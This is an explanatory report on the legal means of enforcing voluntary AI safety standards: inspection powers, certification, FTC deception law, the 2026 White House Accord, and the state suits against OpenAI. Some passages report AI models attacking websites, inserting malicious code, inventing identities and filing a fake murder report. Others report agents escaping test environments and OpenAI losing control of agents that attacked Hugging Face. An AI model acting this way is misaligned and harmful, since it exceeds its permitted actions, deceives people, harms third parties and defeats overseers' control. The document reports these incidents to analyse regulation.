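# Enforcing non-binding AI safety standards: inspection, certification, market restriction and other legal means

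## What is a non-binding AI safety standard, and what would enforcing one involve?

An AI safety standard is a written norm for building, testing or running artificial intelligence systems without causing serious harm. Standards bodies, government agencies, expert panels and AI companies write them. Gupta (2024), in *Industry AI “Standards” May Be a Good Band-Aid*, reported almost 300 in the AI Standards Hub, a public database, and noted that no law required companies to adopt them.

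A standard is non-binding when breaking it is not in itself a breach of law, though another law may still attach a consequence to following or ignoring it. Fryc's *Incentives or Obligations?* explains that Texas, for example, gives a company that follows a recognised AI risk framework an affirmative defence, which is a ground for escaping liability even if the accusation is true. The framework remains voluntary, but the Texas statute is a companion law, meaning a binding law that accompanies a non-binding standard and gives it some legal effect or gives officials power to check related conduct.

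### Five kinds of standard

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission published ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023. It is a management-system standard, which means it covers how an organisation runs itself. ISO (2023) contrasts this approach with "looking at the details of specific AI applications". A company that adopts the standard writes policies, sets objectives, and works through a repeating cycle of planning, doing, checking and correcting. According to IAPP's *ISO standard offers AI Management System template* (2024), an organisation that wants a certificate must follow the standard's clauses, which include identifying its own role (provider, producer, user or partner) and what interested parties expect of it. A certificate is therefore evidence that a developer has a process for managing risk, but weak evidence that anyone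 has tested a particular model.

The best-known government framework is the *AI Risk Management Framework*, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released on 26 January 2023 after several public drafts and workshops. The framework is "intended for voluntary use" in designing, developing, using and evaluating AI. NIST added a supplement on generative AI in July 2024, announced plans for another on critical infrastructure in April 2026, and is now revising the original. NIST is part of the Department of Commerce, but it writes guidance rather than regulations, and Goodwin Procter's *AI Risk Meets Cyber Governance* (2026) describes it as a "non-regulatory" agency.

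A code of practice is a voluntary document that shows one accepted way to meet a legal duty. The European Union published its code for general-purpose AI models (models that can do many tasks and go into many products) on 10 July 2025, after a year of drafting led by thirteen independent experts with more than 1,400 participants. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, says that the code "does not impose obligations" and that the AI Act, a binding law, does. A company that declines to sign the code must therefore still meet its duties under the Act. A company may also sign only part of the code. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, as a signatory to the safety and security chapter alone. Signatories can withdraw at any time (European Commission, 2025).

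China's Standardization Law divides national standards into mandatory ones, which companies must implement, and recommended ones, which the state encourages them to adopt. The letters GB/T mark a recommended standard. GB/T 45654-2025, in force since 1 November 2025, covers generative AI services offered to the public and is far more specific than the NIST framework. Under the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a provider samples each proposed source of training data and rejects it if more than 5 percent of the content is illegal or "unhealthy". At least 90 percent of a model's sampled output must be free of 31 listed risks. Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud and DeepSeek helped to draft the standard, alongside state laboratories and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security. Its stated purposes include supporting the filing and registration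 of AI services, and government oversight departments may use it as a reference. Officials may therefore still ask for compliance when a provider registers a service, even though the standard is only recommended.

The last kind is one that a company writes for itself. A safety framework is a developer's own published plan for finding and limiting severe risks from its models; OpenAI calls its plan the Preparedness Framework. Internal standards can affect what a company releases. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it was holding back the planned release of its Astra 6.1 model because internal testing had found that the model fell short of safety standards (Hürriyet Daily News, *Tech leaders sign AI self-regulation pledge*, 2026). But a company can usually change or overlook its own rules.

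### A rule, a power to look and a power to act

The law separates three things that people often confuse when they ask whether a standard is enforceable. A rule of conduct sets out what a company should do. A power to investigate lets officials find out what it did. A power to act lets them respond, for example by imposing a fine or taking a product off the market.

Any of these can exist without the others. NIST's framework is only a rule of conduct, and of the weakest kind, because nobody has to follow it and NIST neither inspects nor punishes. After a plane crash, investigators from the US National Transportation Safety Board can examine the wreckage and compel people to hand over records, but they cannot fine the airline or ground its fleet. They publish findings and make recommendations. A power to act can also exist where nobody has broken a rule. Under Article 82 of the EU's AI Act,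 once the rules for high-risk AI systems apply, a national authority that finds such a system endangers people must make the company remove the danger, even if the system complies with the Act.

The three can also take effect at different times. The AI Act's duties for providers of general-purpose models became binding on 2 August 2025, but the Commission did not begin enforcing them with fines until 2 August 2026.

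Banking shows the value of a standing power to inspect. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervises national banks in the United States, and OCC (2026) sets out a framework that examiners use to evaluate how banks use AI, or "Super Intelligence", the term that President Trump has told federal agencies to use. Banking law had long given examiners the right to examine a bank's affairs, so they could ask about AI without a new AI statute. No American agency has a comparable general right to inspect an AI developer and read its test results.

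The practical effect depends on whether an official lacks a rule to enforce, the power to investigate or the power to act. An official who cannot investigate learns of a broken commitment only if the company admits it or somebody leaks it. One who can investigate but do nothing more can only publish the findings. An official who can act but has no rule to enforce must prove that the product is dangerous, which is much harder for an AI model than proving that the company skipped a required step.

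### Who checks, and with whose consent

Six words recur in any discussion of enforcement, and everyday speech blurs several of them.

| Term | What happens | Who does it | Does the company have to agree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection | Officials examine premises, records, staff or models | Public officials | Not if a law gives them the power; otherwise yes |
| Request for information | Officials demand documents or answers in writing, before or instead of a visit | Public officials | Not if a law backs the demand; otherwise yes |
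| Audit | Someone other than the company's own staff checks it against stated criteria | Usually a private firm | Usually, by contract, though a law can require an audit |
| Certification | An independent body formally states that a product or organisation meets a named standard | A certification body, usually private | Yes: the company applies for it |
| Accreditation | An outside body confirms that a certifier is competent to certify | An accreditation body, often one per country | The certifier applies; the company it certifies plays no part |
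| Market restriction | Officials stop, limit, withdraw or recall a product or service | Public officials, sometimes through a court | No |

"Inspection" also has a technical sense. ISO's *Conformity assessment* uses the word for regularly checking a product against set criteria, such as checking that a fire extinguisher still works. A private firm can do this kind of checking. In the table, inspection means a public act, which raises the legal question of where the official gets the authority.

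ISO writes the standard but issues no certificates, and it does not let anyone use its logo in connection with certification. A separate body, such as the British firm BSI, audits a company and certifies it to ISO/IEC 42001. UKAS, the United Kingdom's national accreditation body, has accredited BSI, confirming that it is competent to do this. BSI's *ISO/IEC 42001* describes the firm as the first that UKAS accredited for the standard. Accreditors work from a separate standard, ISO/IEC 42006, which also covers the suspension and withdrawal of certificates, according to iTeh Standards' *ISO/IEC 42006:2025*.

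Accreditation, an outside check on certifiers, is not compulsory, so an unaccredited certifier can still sell certificates. ISO cautions that such a certifier is not necessarily disreputable. A company that loses its certificate can go on selling its product unless a law or a customer's contract makes the certificate a condition of sale, as happens in some industries.

### Why governments choose voluntary standards, and why critics object

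Governments that choose voluntary standards usually want to move faster than legislation or formal standard-setting allows. The EU's code took a year to draft, whereas artificialintelligenceact.eu's *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* expects the official European standards for the same models in August 2027 or later. Once such harmonised standards exist, a company that follows them can gain a presumption of conformity, meaning that it is legally presumed to have met the matching duty unless someone shows otherwise. Officials also lack the technical knowledge. Hadfield and Clark (2026), in *Regulatory Markets*, argue that almost all government efforts to regulate AI have turned to standards organisations outside government because legislatures and regulators struggle to turn legal commands into technical requirements quickly enough. Governments can also have political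 reasons to prefer voluntary standards. In February 2026 the American Bankers Association and eight other trade groups urged the Commerce Department to keep the core of the NIST framework, praising it as "robust, flexible, voluntary and risk-based", as ABA Banking Journal's *ABA, associations ask administration to retain AI risk management framework* (2026) reported. A government that wants to avoid new regulation can still obtain promises, as the Trump administration did with the White House Accord of September 2026, a voluntary safety agreement that six large AI companies signed.

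The main objection is about who decides. Hadfield and Clark, one of whom works at the AI developer Anthropic, accept the technical case but object that the result is a democratic deficit. They think people who answer to voters should decide how much risk to accept for how much innovation, because that is a question of values. *The Handover of AI Standard-Setting*, an essay in Just Security, adds that where official standards arrive late, companies' own compliance documents fill the gap, and regulators and courts may end up judging companies by a measure the companies wrote. It cites the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority's risk-scoring algorithm wrongly accused about 26,000 families of fraud. That case only partly supports the critics, because the authority had no published benchmark for acceptable error, voluntary or binding, and even a voluntary one would have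 given outsiders something to point to. Gupta objects that companies apply voluntary practices unevenly. Meta, for example, disclosed the pre-training data for its first LLaMA model but not for Llama 2, and nothing obliged it to be consistent.

### A test case: the promise and the untested model

In a hypothetical case, a developer of general-purpose AI models publishes a safety framework on its website, promising that an outside evaluator will test every new model before release. No law required the promise, and the company signed no contract with any government. Some months later, it starts selling a new model that is one of the most capable on the market. The company's own staff ran their usual tests and were satisfied, but no outside evaluator has tested the model. The model has not yet harmed anyone, but people outside the company don't know whether it is dangerous.

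The invented developer's promise to have every model independently evaluated is stricter than the commitment in the EU code. Signatories to the code also commit to independent external evaluation, but Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) describes two exceptions: the company has already shown the model to be comparably safe, or it made reasonable efforts to find a qualified evaluator and failed. The developer's promise includes neither exception.

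An official who hears of the release might first want to see the records. These would include any correspondence with evaluators, the internal test results, and any record of who approved the release and whether that person remembered the promise. The official could begin by asking for them in a letter, and the company might well answer. If it refuses, the official can inspect the records only if the law grants the power to do so.

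The official might also demand a test. This goes further than reading, because the company must help produce evidence that does not yet exist. Some testing needs no legal power, because the model is on sale and an official can buy access and question it like any other customer. But a customer sees only the finished product, with its safeguards on. Only the developer can provide the much greater access that the EU code has signatories give outside evaluators, which includes the model's internal activations, its chains of thought, and the versions with the fewest safety measures.

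Or the official might want to stop the model by ordering the company to suspend sales until an outsider has tested it. This market restriction would work only if the model runs on the company's own servers. If the company had published the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), no order could recall the copies people had downloaded. Stopping the model is also the hardest of the three to justify, because the official can so far show only that the company broke a promise. A lesser order could make the company correct the statement on its website, but the untested model would remain on sale.

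## Can a regulator inspect a company against a standard that no law requires?

A regulator can inspect a company against a voluntary standard only if the company agrees or some other law already gives the regulator a right to inspect. A public agency has only the powers that law gives it, and publishing a standard does not add to them. An agency can still use a voluntary standard during an inspection that it may lawfully make anyway, much as US bank examiners do when they ask about AI.

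### Entering the premises

On 11 September 1975, an inspector from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace safety agency, asked to see the working areas of an electrical and plumbing business in Pocatello, Idaho. Nobody had complained about the firm; its name had come up in the agency's selection process. The owner, Ferrol "Bill" Barlow, asked for a search warrant and refused when he learned there was none. The US Supreme Court ruled for Barlow in *Marshall v. Barlow's, Inc* (1978).

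He won even though a statute authorised OSHA's inspectors to enter any workplace at reasonable times and did not require a warrant. By five votes to three, the justices held that the Fourth Amendment, which bars unreasonable searches, protects business premises as well as homes, so the inspector needed either the owner's consent or a warrant. The majority kept an exception for closely regulated trades such as liquor and firearms, because people who enter those trades know that the government has long supervised them. In other trades, Justice White wrote, an inspector without a warrant "stands in no better position than a member of the public".

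Such a warrant is fairly easy to get. The agency does not have to suspect a violation if it can show that it chose the business under a neutral plan, based for instance on how many people work in each industry and how often the agency wants to visit. But the judge must also find that a statute authorises the inspection. An official who wanted to check an AI developer against NIST's voluntary framework could draw up a neutral plan but would have no statute to cite. The exception for closely regulated trades would not help either, since AI development has no long history of federal supervision. Even the three dissenters, who would have let OSHA in without a warrant, relied on Congress having authorised the visits.

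### Demanding documents

Agencies have more freedom when they demand written information. In 1947 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business conduct, ordered a group of salt producers to report in detail on how they were obeying an earlier order about pricing. Morton Salt and International Salt refused, arguing that the Commission was on a "fishing expedition" because it had not accused them of any new violation.

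In *United States v. Morton Salt Co.* (1950), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against companies that had resisted a federal agency's demand for information. Justice Jackson wrote that an agency Congress has told to enforce a law can investigate on mere suspicion that someone is breaking it, or simply to make sure that nobody is. The agency's demand stands if it meets three conditions: the inquiry is within the agency's authority, the demand is not too indefinite, and the information is reasonably relevant. A demand can still fail if it is very sweeping and has little to do with the matter under inquiry.

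For a voluntary standard, the most important condition is authority. Jackson pointed out that the section of the FTC's statute on unfair competition "confers no power to investigate". The Commission could require reports from companies only because a separate section allowed it to. Agencies without such a section can write letters, but no court will enforce them. NTIA's *Regulatory Enforcement* (2024), part of a US Commerce Department report on AI accountability, quotes Alex Engler of the Brookings Institution, who surveyed agencies in 2023 and wrote that many lacked the authority to subpoena data, code and models.

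Under the same ruling, an agency can also ask about a voluntary standard if a statute covers the company's conduct and the answer is relevant to that statute. A company cannot refuse to hand over its test records just because the standard that led to the tests was optional.

### Guidance does not fill the gap

An agency might try to avoid the problem by announcing that, in its view, an existing law already requires what the standard recommends. American agencies often publish such interpretations, called interpretive rules, because they can do so without the public consultation that binding regulations usually need. But in *Perez v. Mortg. Bankers Ass'n* (2015), which arose from a dispute over Labor Department letters about overtime pay for mortgage-loan officers, the U.S. Supreme Court said that interpretive rules lack the force of law and that courts do not treat them as if they had it.

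Unlike an interpretive rule, NIST's framework does not explain a statute that binds someone, so it has even less legal force against a company that ignores it. To make the framework compulsory, an agency would need a statute that lets it write rules on the subject, and would then normally have to propose the rule and take public comments.

European law takes a similar approach. Under Article 5 of the Treaty on European Union, the EU may act only within the powers that its member states have conferred on it, and Article 13 applies the same limit to each of its institutions. The EU's Court of Justice applied this principle to inspections in *Hoechst* (1989), a case about surprise visits to a chemical company that the European Commission suspected of price-fixing. The court held that any official intervention in the private affairs of a person or company must have a legal basis. The Commission's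 power to inspect an AI developer therefore has to come from the AI Act, and the developer's signature on the EU's voluntary code is not enough by itself.

### Testing by agreement

A regulator needs none of this if the company consents. Countries consent to inspection when they invite foreign experts to review their nuclear plants, and the Court in Barlow's case expected most businesses to let inspectors in voluntarily. The British and American governments rely almost entirely on consent to test the most capable AI models. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which the government set up in 2023, and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a unit of NIST, test models before release because developers agree to provide them.

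CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic had already renegotiated their 2024 agreements, so every major American developer was now taking part, as Tom's Hardware reported in *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the agreements cover evaluation before release, assessment afterwards and research. CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Developers often hand over versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, so evaluators can measure what a model can do when it does not refuse. Evaluators from other parts of the government may join, and some testing can take place in classified settings.

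NIST announced no penalty for a company that refuses a test or leaves the arrangement, and no rule about publishing results. CAISI is poorly placed to impose a penalty because, as of May, it had no permanent legal standing and Congress had passed none of the bills that would give it one.

The British institute has published unfavourable findings about its partners' models. In August 2026 it reported that OpenAI and Anthropic models had taken unapproved actions during evaluations, including attacks on websites and attempts to insert malicious code, according to Reporter.gr's *ΗΠΑ*, a Greek news report. TRT Haber's *Anthropic'in yapay zekası sahte cinayet ihbarında bulundu*, a Turkish report from October, describes one case in which Anthropic's Mythos 5 invented identities, contacted real people and tried to add malicious code to a widely used open-source project. The institute called this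 the most serious case of AI deception documented so far.

A few weeks after those findings, the institute learned how little it can do when a company does not give it access. Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without submitting it to the AISI, which had never before missed a pre-release evaluation of an Anthropic model. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* reported that the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, wrote to a parliamentary committee that, according to Anthropic, no organisation outside the United States had access. He also wrote that the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

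Later that month the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give the British institute new models until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), citing the Telegraph, reported on 12 October that the Trump administration had changed its mind, which reopened access. In the intervening weeks, the institute could ask for the models and tell Parliament that it had not received one, but it had no legal means of getting them.

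### The American plans of summer 2026

The United States has added a second voluntary scheme beside CAISI's agreements, for models that are good at hacking. President Trump created it on 2 June 2026 through Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). Under the order, officials develop a classified process for measuring a model's cyber capabilities, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can ask the government whether a model qualifies. They can then give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, under terms that protect confidentiality and intellectual property.

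The same section of Trump's order states that nothing in it authorises a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for new models. An official could not use the order to hold back a model whose developer had never offered it for testing.

The White House said on 3 August that it had finished the framework, but it did not disclose the document, the metrics or a start date (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). It had still not published the framework on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. One reason to keep the tests secret is that a public list of hacking benchmarks would help attackers and let developers train for the test. But secrecy also prevents outsiders from knowing what a developer agrees to when it joins, or whether a developer that claims to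 have passed has met a demanding standard.

In October the administration's new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, declared that reporting and fixing security incidents was a national security duty and no longer voluntary. UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents*, which relays an Axios report, notes that the government had not said how it would check compliance or what sanctions it might impose. The declaration restates any reporting duty that a statute already imposes, but, like guidance, it cannot create a new one.

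By mid-November, task force officials had instead met to urge agencies to limit companies' legal liability for cyber incidents for 12 months, as an incentive to report more of them, according to Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*, an Arabic report based on Bloomberg. At the same meeting they discussed pre-release testing, which still relied on the June order and voluntary participation.

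### Is consent enough?

The case for voluntary testing is stronger than its critics sometimes admit. An inspector with a warrant can inspect premises and records, but may struggle to make a company's engineers prepare a special version of a model and explain how to run it. Cooperative developers routinely do both. The British findings on Mythos 5 came from voluntary access, and the institute published them even though they embarrassed a company it depends on. Kanishka Narayan, the UK's AI minister, has said that Britain is the only country outside the United States with access to almost every frontier model from the major Western companies.

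Governments have learned much less from voluntary access about how the companies behave. Both institutes test models, but neither has announced any arrangement to read a developer's internal records or check whether it followed its own safety framework. Several of the worst incidents of 2026 became public in other ways. According to TRT Haber, Anthropic waited more than two months before telling the Philadelphia police that one of its models had sent them an invented report of a murder. It also told the State Department that a test model had submitted 20 visa applications through a public form, one in May and 19 in August. Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI model had got into files on a government website. Testing before release could not have caught all of this and was not designed to.

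Developers also tend to be least willing to consent to a test when it matters most, because those in a hurry or expecting a bad result have the strongest reason to skip it and face no legal penalty for doing so. The September episode raises a different worry, since the British institute lost access after a foreign government intervened, regardless of what the developers wanted.

### The threat of a law

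Governments that rely on consent often remind companies that they could legislate. In August 2026 Narayan told Reuters that Britain could bring in binding rules if its voluntary arrangements stopped protecting the public adequately, according to IBTimes UK's *Britain Signals AI Regulation Could Follow*. He did not commit to a particular kind of law.

A threat like this can work because a company that expects regulation if it refuses may find testing cheaper, and it can use its record of cooperation to argue that no law is necessary. The American agreements of May 2026 loosely fit this account. CAISI announced them a day after reports that the White House was considering mandatory review of models before release. A day is too short to negotiate such agreements, so the reports cannot have prompted them, although the companies may have foreseen the possibility earlier. Four weeks later Trump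 signed an order that ruled out mandatory review under the new scheme, and five major developers were still taking part in CAISI's testing. Fear of a licensing law is therefore unlikely to be their only motive. They may also want the government's expertise, goodwill or business.

The British threat looks weaker. Ministers had said they were willing to bind the developers of the most powerful models, but by August Britain still had no dedicated AI law. Anthropic left the AISI out of its Mythos 5.1 testing within weeks of Narayan's interview. The US government could do more to Anthropic than pass a law about testing. Earlier in the year it had blocked the company from releasing its latest models to any foreign national, according to Business Standard. To compete with that pressure, British ministers need a bill that companies expect Parliament to pass. *UK to call for AI security as White House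 reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) reported in October that the British government was preparing tougher AI security measures and a call for international regulation, which may be a step towards such a bill.

### What the official can do about the untested model

The hypothetical developer promised that an outside evaluator would test every new model, then released one untested. Suppose an official at CAISI or the AISI notices, and no statute covers the matter. The official can write to the company and ask for its records of the release, but the company can answer in part or not at all.

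The official can also ask for a copy of the model with its safeguards removed, but NIST has announced no penalty for refusing, even for a developer that has signed an agreement like those of May 2026. The official can still buy access to the model, since an inspector may see whatever the public sees. The official can also listen to an employee who comes forward, because the Court in Barlow's case left workers free to report what they observe and the government free to use it. An American official would need a warrant to search the company's offices, and would have no statute to cite in the application.

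The official's position is much stronger if the letter comes from an agency that enforces a law against misleading customers and can demand reports. The broken promise is then relevant to a statute, the agency could meet the three conditions from the Morton Salt case, and the company can no longer safely ignore the letter. In the United States that agency is the FTC, which began preparing for legal action against AI companies over product safety in the autumn of 2026.

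## Can a company be punished for breaking a safety promise it made freely?

A company can usually abandon a voluntary safety practice without penalty. But if it has told customers or investors about the practice, abandoning it quietly may mislead them, and American law punishes that even when the company had no obligation to make the promise. The law works best when the promise is specific, public and important to buyers. Many AI safety promises lack at least one of these qualities, including parts of the best-known promise, which six companies made at the White House in September 2026.

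### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six executives signed a one-page document called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. As Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, reported, the executives were Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk of xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Republic World's *'Morally Binding' But Voluntary* quotes most of the text. It describes four layers of controls and audits for each company:

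1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during training and after release. They cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and should stop models from hacking into systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
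4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all these people and makes sure the company acts on them.

The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and accepted that it may make sense to turn the four steps into law over time.

The National Law Review points out that the accord contains no penalties, names no agency to supervise the companies and sets up no government certification. The accord also does not specify who counts as independent, what methods an auditor should use or whether anyone outside the company will see the results. A developer can therefore choose and pay its own evaluator, keep the report private and announce that it passed.

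Trump called the accord "morally binding". He said that a committee of about ten people would watch over it and that he would name someone to oversee it. The accord gives them no legal power over the companies.

### What makes a broken promise deceptive

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans "unfair or deceptive" business practices. Congress did not define deception, so the FTC set out its own test in 1983, and courts have broadly accepted it. The International Center for Law & Economics, a research group that often criticises regulation, summarises the test as a material representation, omission or promise that is likely to mislead reasonable consumers.

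The FTC must first identify a representation, which can be a direct statement, an implication or a misleading silence. *Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren't "Just Voluntary"* (2023), a legal commentary on an earlier set of White House pledges, notes that a promise can count whether a company makes it in a privacy policy, a blog post or a public forum. A safety framework on a company's website therefore qualifies if it contains claims that can be true or false, such as "An outside laboratory tests each of our models." Lawyers use the term puffery for statements too vague to disprove, such as "We take safety seriously."

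The representation must also be likely to mislead people who read it reasonably. The FTC does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone or that anyone lost money. It looks at the net impression, the overall message an ordinary reader would take away, so cautious wording in the small print may not protect the company.

Implied claims are harder to prove. Sayyed (2026), in comments published by the think tank TechFreedom, relies on a case about Kraft's advertisements for cheese slices. Under that case, the FTC can decide for itself what an advertisement implies only if the implication is reasonably clear from the advertisement itself. Otherwise the FTC needs evidence of how consumers understood the advertisement, such as a survey.

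A promise about the future is hard to call false, because a company may sincerely intend to keep it and later change its mind. The FTC usually treats a standing promise as a description of what the company does now. If a customer reads the promise after the company has stopped the practice, it is false, whatever the company intended when it wrote it.

Finally, the claim must be material, meaning likely to affect a consumer's decision about the product. The FTC presumes that express claims and claims about health or safety are material, though a company can rebut this with evidence. This is the hardest part of the test for AI developers' safety pledges to meet, because a promise to test whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon protects strangers far more than the person paying for a chatbot. But people sometimes consider the effects on others when they buy, and the FTC already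 pursues sellers who make false environmental claims, where the buyer gains little personally.

### Could the FTC enforce the accord?

The 2023 commentary argued that the FTC could enforce the pledges seven companies had made at the Biden White House. Senior executives had affirmed them in public, several companies had repeated them on their websites, and some pledges, such as internal and external testing, were specific enough to check. The FTC had already brought cases against companies that falsely claimed to comply with voluntary programmes for transferring Europeans' data to the United States; 14 companies settled such charges in 2014. It had also challenged false claims of following the advertising industry's own codes.

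The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, applies the same reasoning to the 2026 accord. It suggests that the companies, by making their commitments public, may have allowed the FTC to punish them for any breach, and it welcomes this as a flexible alternative to licensing. The National Law Review, by contrast, describes the lack of any legal consequence as an obvious limitation of voluntary commitments.

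Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* criticizes the wording of the accord, whose signatories "believe" that each company "should" implement the four layers. The writer, who worked on binding agreements at CFIUS, the US committee that reviews foreign investments for security risks, says any government lawyer would strike out both words because nobody can show that such a statement is false. The companies use "will" only when they promise to meet regularly.

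This is a good objection to the sentence it quotes, but the signatories also wrote, near the end, that "each of our companies are committed to doing this", and an FTC lawyer would start with that statement. Some of the commitments are also easy to check, such as having an external auditor and an independent board committee. Whether a company's controls are "robust" is a matter of opinion, so a company with weak controls could probably defend using the word.

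Companies could also argue that they were addressing the president and the press rather than consumers. That would be difficult, because they wrote that the four layers would give their customers and the public confidence in the technology. The FTC would still have a stronger case against a company that repeated the commitment in its sales material.

No court has resolved the argument. Most of the FTC's privacy cases ended in settlements, as the 2023 commentary concedes, so judges have had few chances to rule on the theory behind them. Deception law also gives companies a reason to avoid precise promises, because it can punish a developer for breaking one but not for promising nothing. A cautious legal department might therefore make the next safety framework vaguer.

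### The 2026 investigation

The FTC can investigate before it settles any of these questions. Its main tool is the civil investigative demand, often called a civil subpoena, which can require documents, written answers and sworn testimony. A company can ask the Commission to narrow or withdraw the demand. If the company refuses to comply, the Commission must ask a federal court to enforce the demand. A demand gives the agency access to existing test results, but does not clearly entitle it to run new tests on an unreleased model.

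The Commission confirmed on 30 September, the day after the accord, that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies over risks to consumers. It had opened the investigation in the summer, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*. By then, Anthropic and OpenAI had both reported that AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) had escaped test environments and attacked other computer systems.

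Curi (2026) reported in *Scoop* in mid-October that the FTC had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic. Each subpoena is more than 50 pages long, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms*. The subpoenas cover safety incidents, safeguards, marketing materials and privacy policies. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* adds that the agency reportedly planned to seek testimony from top executives and to send demands to other AI companies later. The FTC was still gathering evidence at that point.

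The FTC's request for marketing materials suggests that it is considering a deception case, which would require comparing the companies' claims with their conduct. Investigators are also asking whether the companies took reasonable precautions, which points towards the ban on unfair practices. That ban covers conduct that causes substantial injury, if consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury and the conduct's benefits do not outweigh it. An unfairness case does not require a promise. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson suggested in September that developers should be liable for harm when they instruct AI agents in cybersecurity tests that result in hacks. The accord is unlikely to matter much to the incidents that started the investigation, because they happened before anyone signed it.

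The current Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is willing to apply deception law to AI. On 1 July it proposed a policy statement under which a company may be deceiving consumers if it distorts a model's answers to serve undisclosed aims, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). Sayyed objects that the FTC inferred one implied promise for a whole industry from different companies' marketing. A case about a single company's written testing pledge would avoid that problem.

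### An order first, and money later

The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first deceptive statement. It files a complaint, which the company either settles or contests. If the FTC wins, it orders the company to stop. A company that breaches the order faces civil penalties of more than $50,000 for each violation, which the government has to seek in court. The FTC can seek penalties earlier in some cases, such as when a company breaks one of its trade rules, but it has no rule about AI safety testing.

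In 2011 Google settled FTC charges over its Buzz social network and accepted an order that barred it from misrepresenting its privacy practices. The next year it paid $22.5 million to settle charges that it had breached the order by misleading users of Apple's Safari browser about tracking. The FTC also alleged that Google had breached the order by falsely claiming to follow a voluntary advertising industry code.

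In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the Supreme Court made it harder for the FTC to recover money. Scott Tucker's payday-lending business had misled borrowers about the cost of their loans, and a lower court had ordered $1.27 billion in restitution and disgorgement (repayment of wrongful gains). The justices unanimously held that the section of the FTC Act the agency had sued under allows injunctions but not orders to hand over money. The FTC can still seek compensation for consumers by a slower route. It must normally win an administrative order first, then show that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent.

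An order can still be a serious burden, because FTC orders typically last 20 years and often impose new duties. Google's 2011 order required independent assessments of its privacy programme every two years. An AI developer that broke a promise of outside testing might therefore become legally bound to arrange it. The Cato Institute worries that the accord leaves the government free to impose whatever sanctions it likes. The FTC Act partly addresses that concern because the agency must follow these steps, but it does not limit what other parts of the government may do under other laws, such as export controls.

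### State consumer law and the California suit

Every state has a law against misleading consumers, and many let the attorney general seek penalties for a first offence. Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June 2026. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) reports that the state is seeking up to $10,000 per violation and that the ten counts include negligence, fraudulent misrepresentation and breaches of Florida's consumer law. Eight state attorneys general filed a separate consumer protection suit in October.

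California's suit bears more directly on voluntary safety promises. Attorney General Rob Bonta filed it in San Francisco on 16 November 2026, after OpenAI agents attacked the AI model-hosting platform Hugging Face in July. According to his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, hundreds of agents running on experimental models took part over about two and a half days. OpenAI learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it. The company later told Bonta's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing.

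Bonta relies on two general laws. California's Unfair Competition Law forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Under it, he alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested models under strict control and constant oversight, when it was ignoring or missing signs of escape and failing to follow its own internal policies. The state uses that failure as evidence that the assurances were misleading.

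The other claim is public nuisance, which covers conduct that harms a community or a considerable number of people. It does not depend on a promise, so it could apply to a developer that never published a safety framework. California also has a newer statute requiring large developers to publish and follow safety frameworks, but the complaint's title page cites only the two older laws.

California wants the court to order changes in how OpenAI works, make it give up profits from the alleged misconduct, and impose penalties of $2,500 per violation on each defendant, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. The total penalty depends heavily on how a court counts violations. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants. The rate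 was $1,250 per violation, and the total was that high because the company had distributed so many misleading documents.

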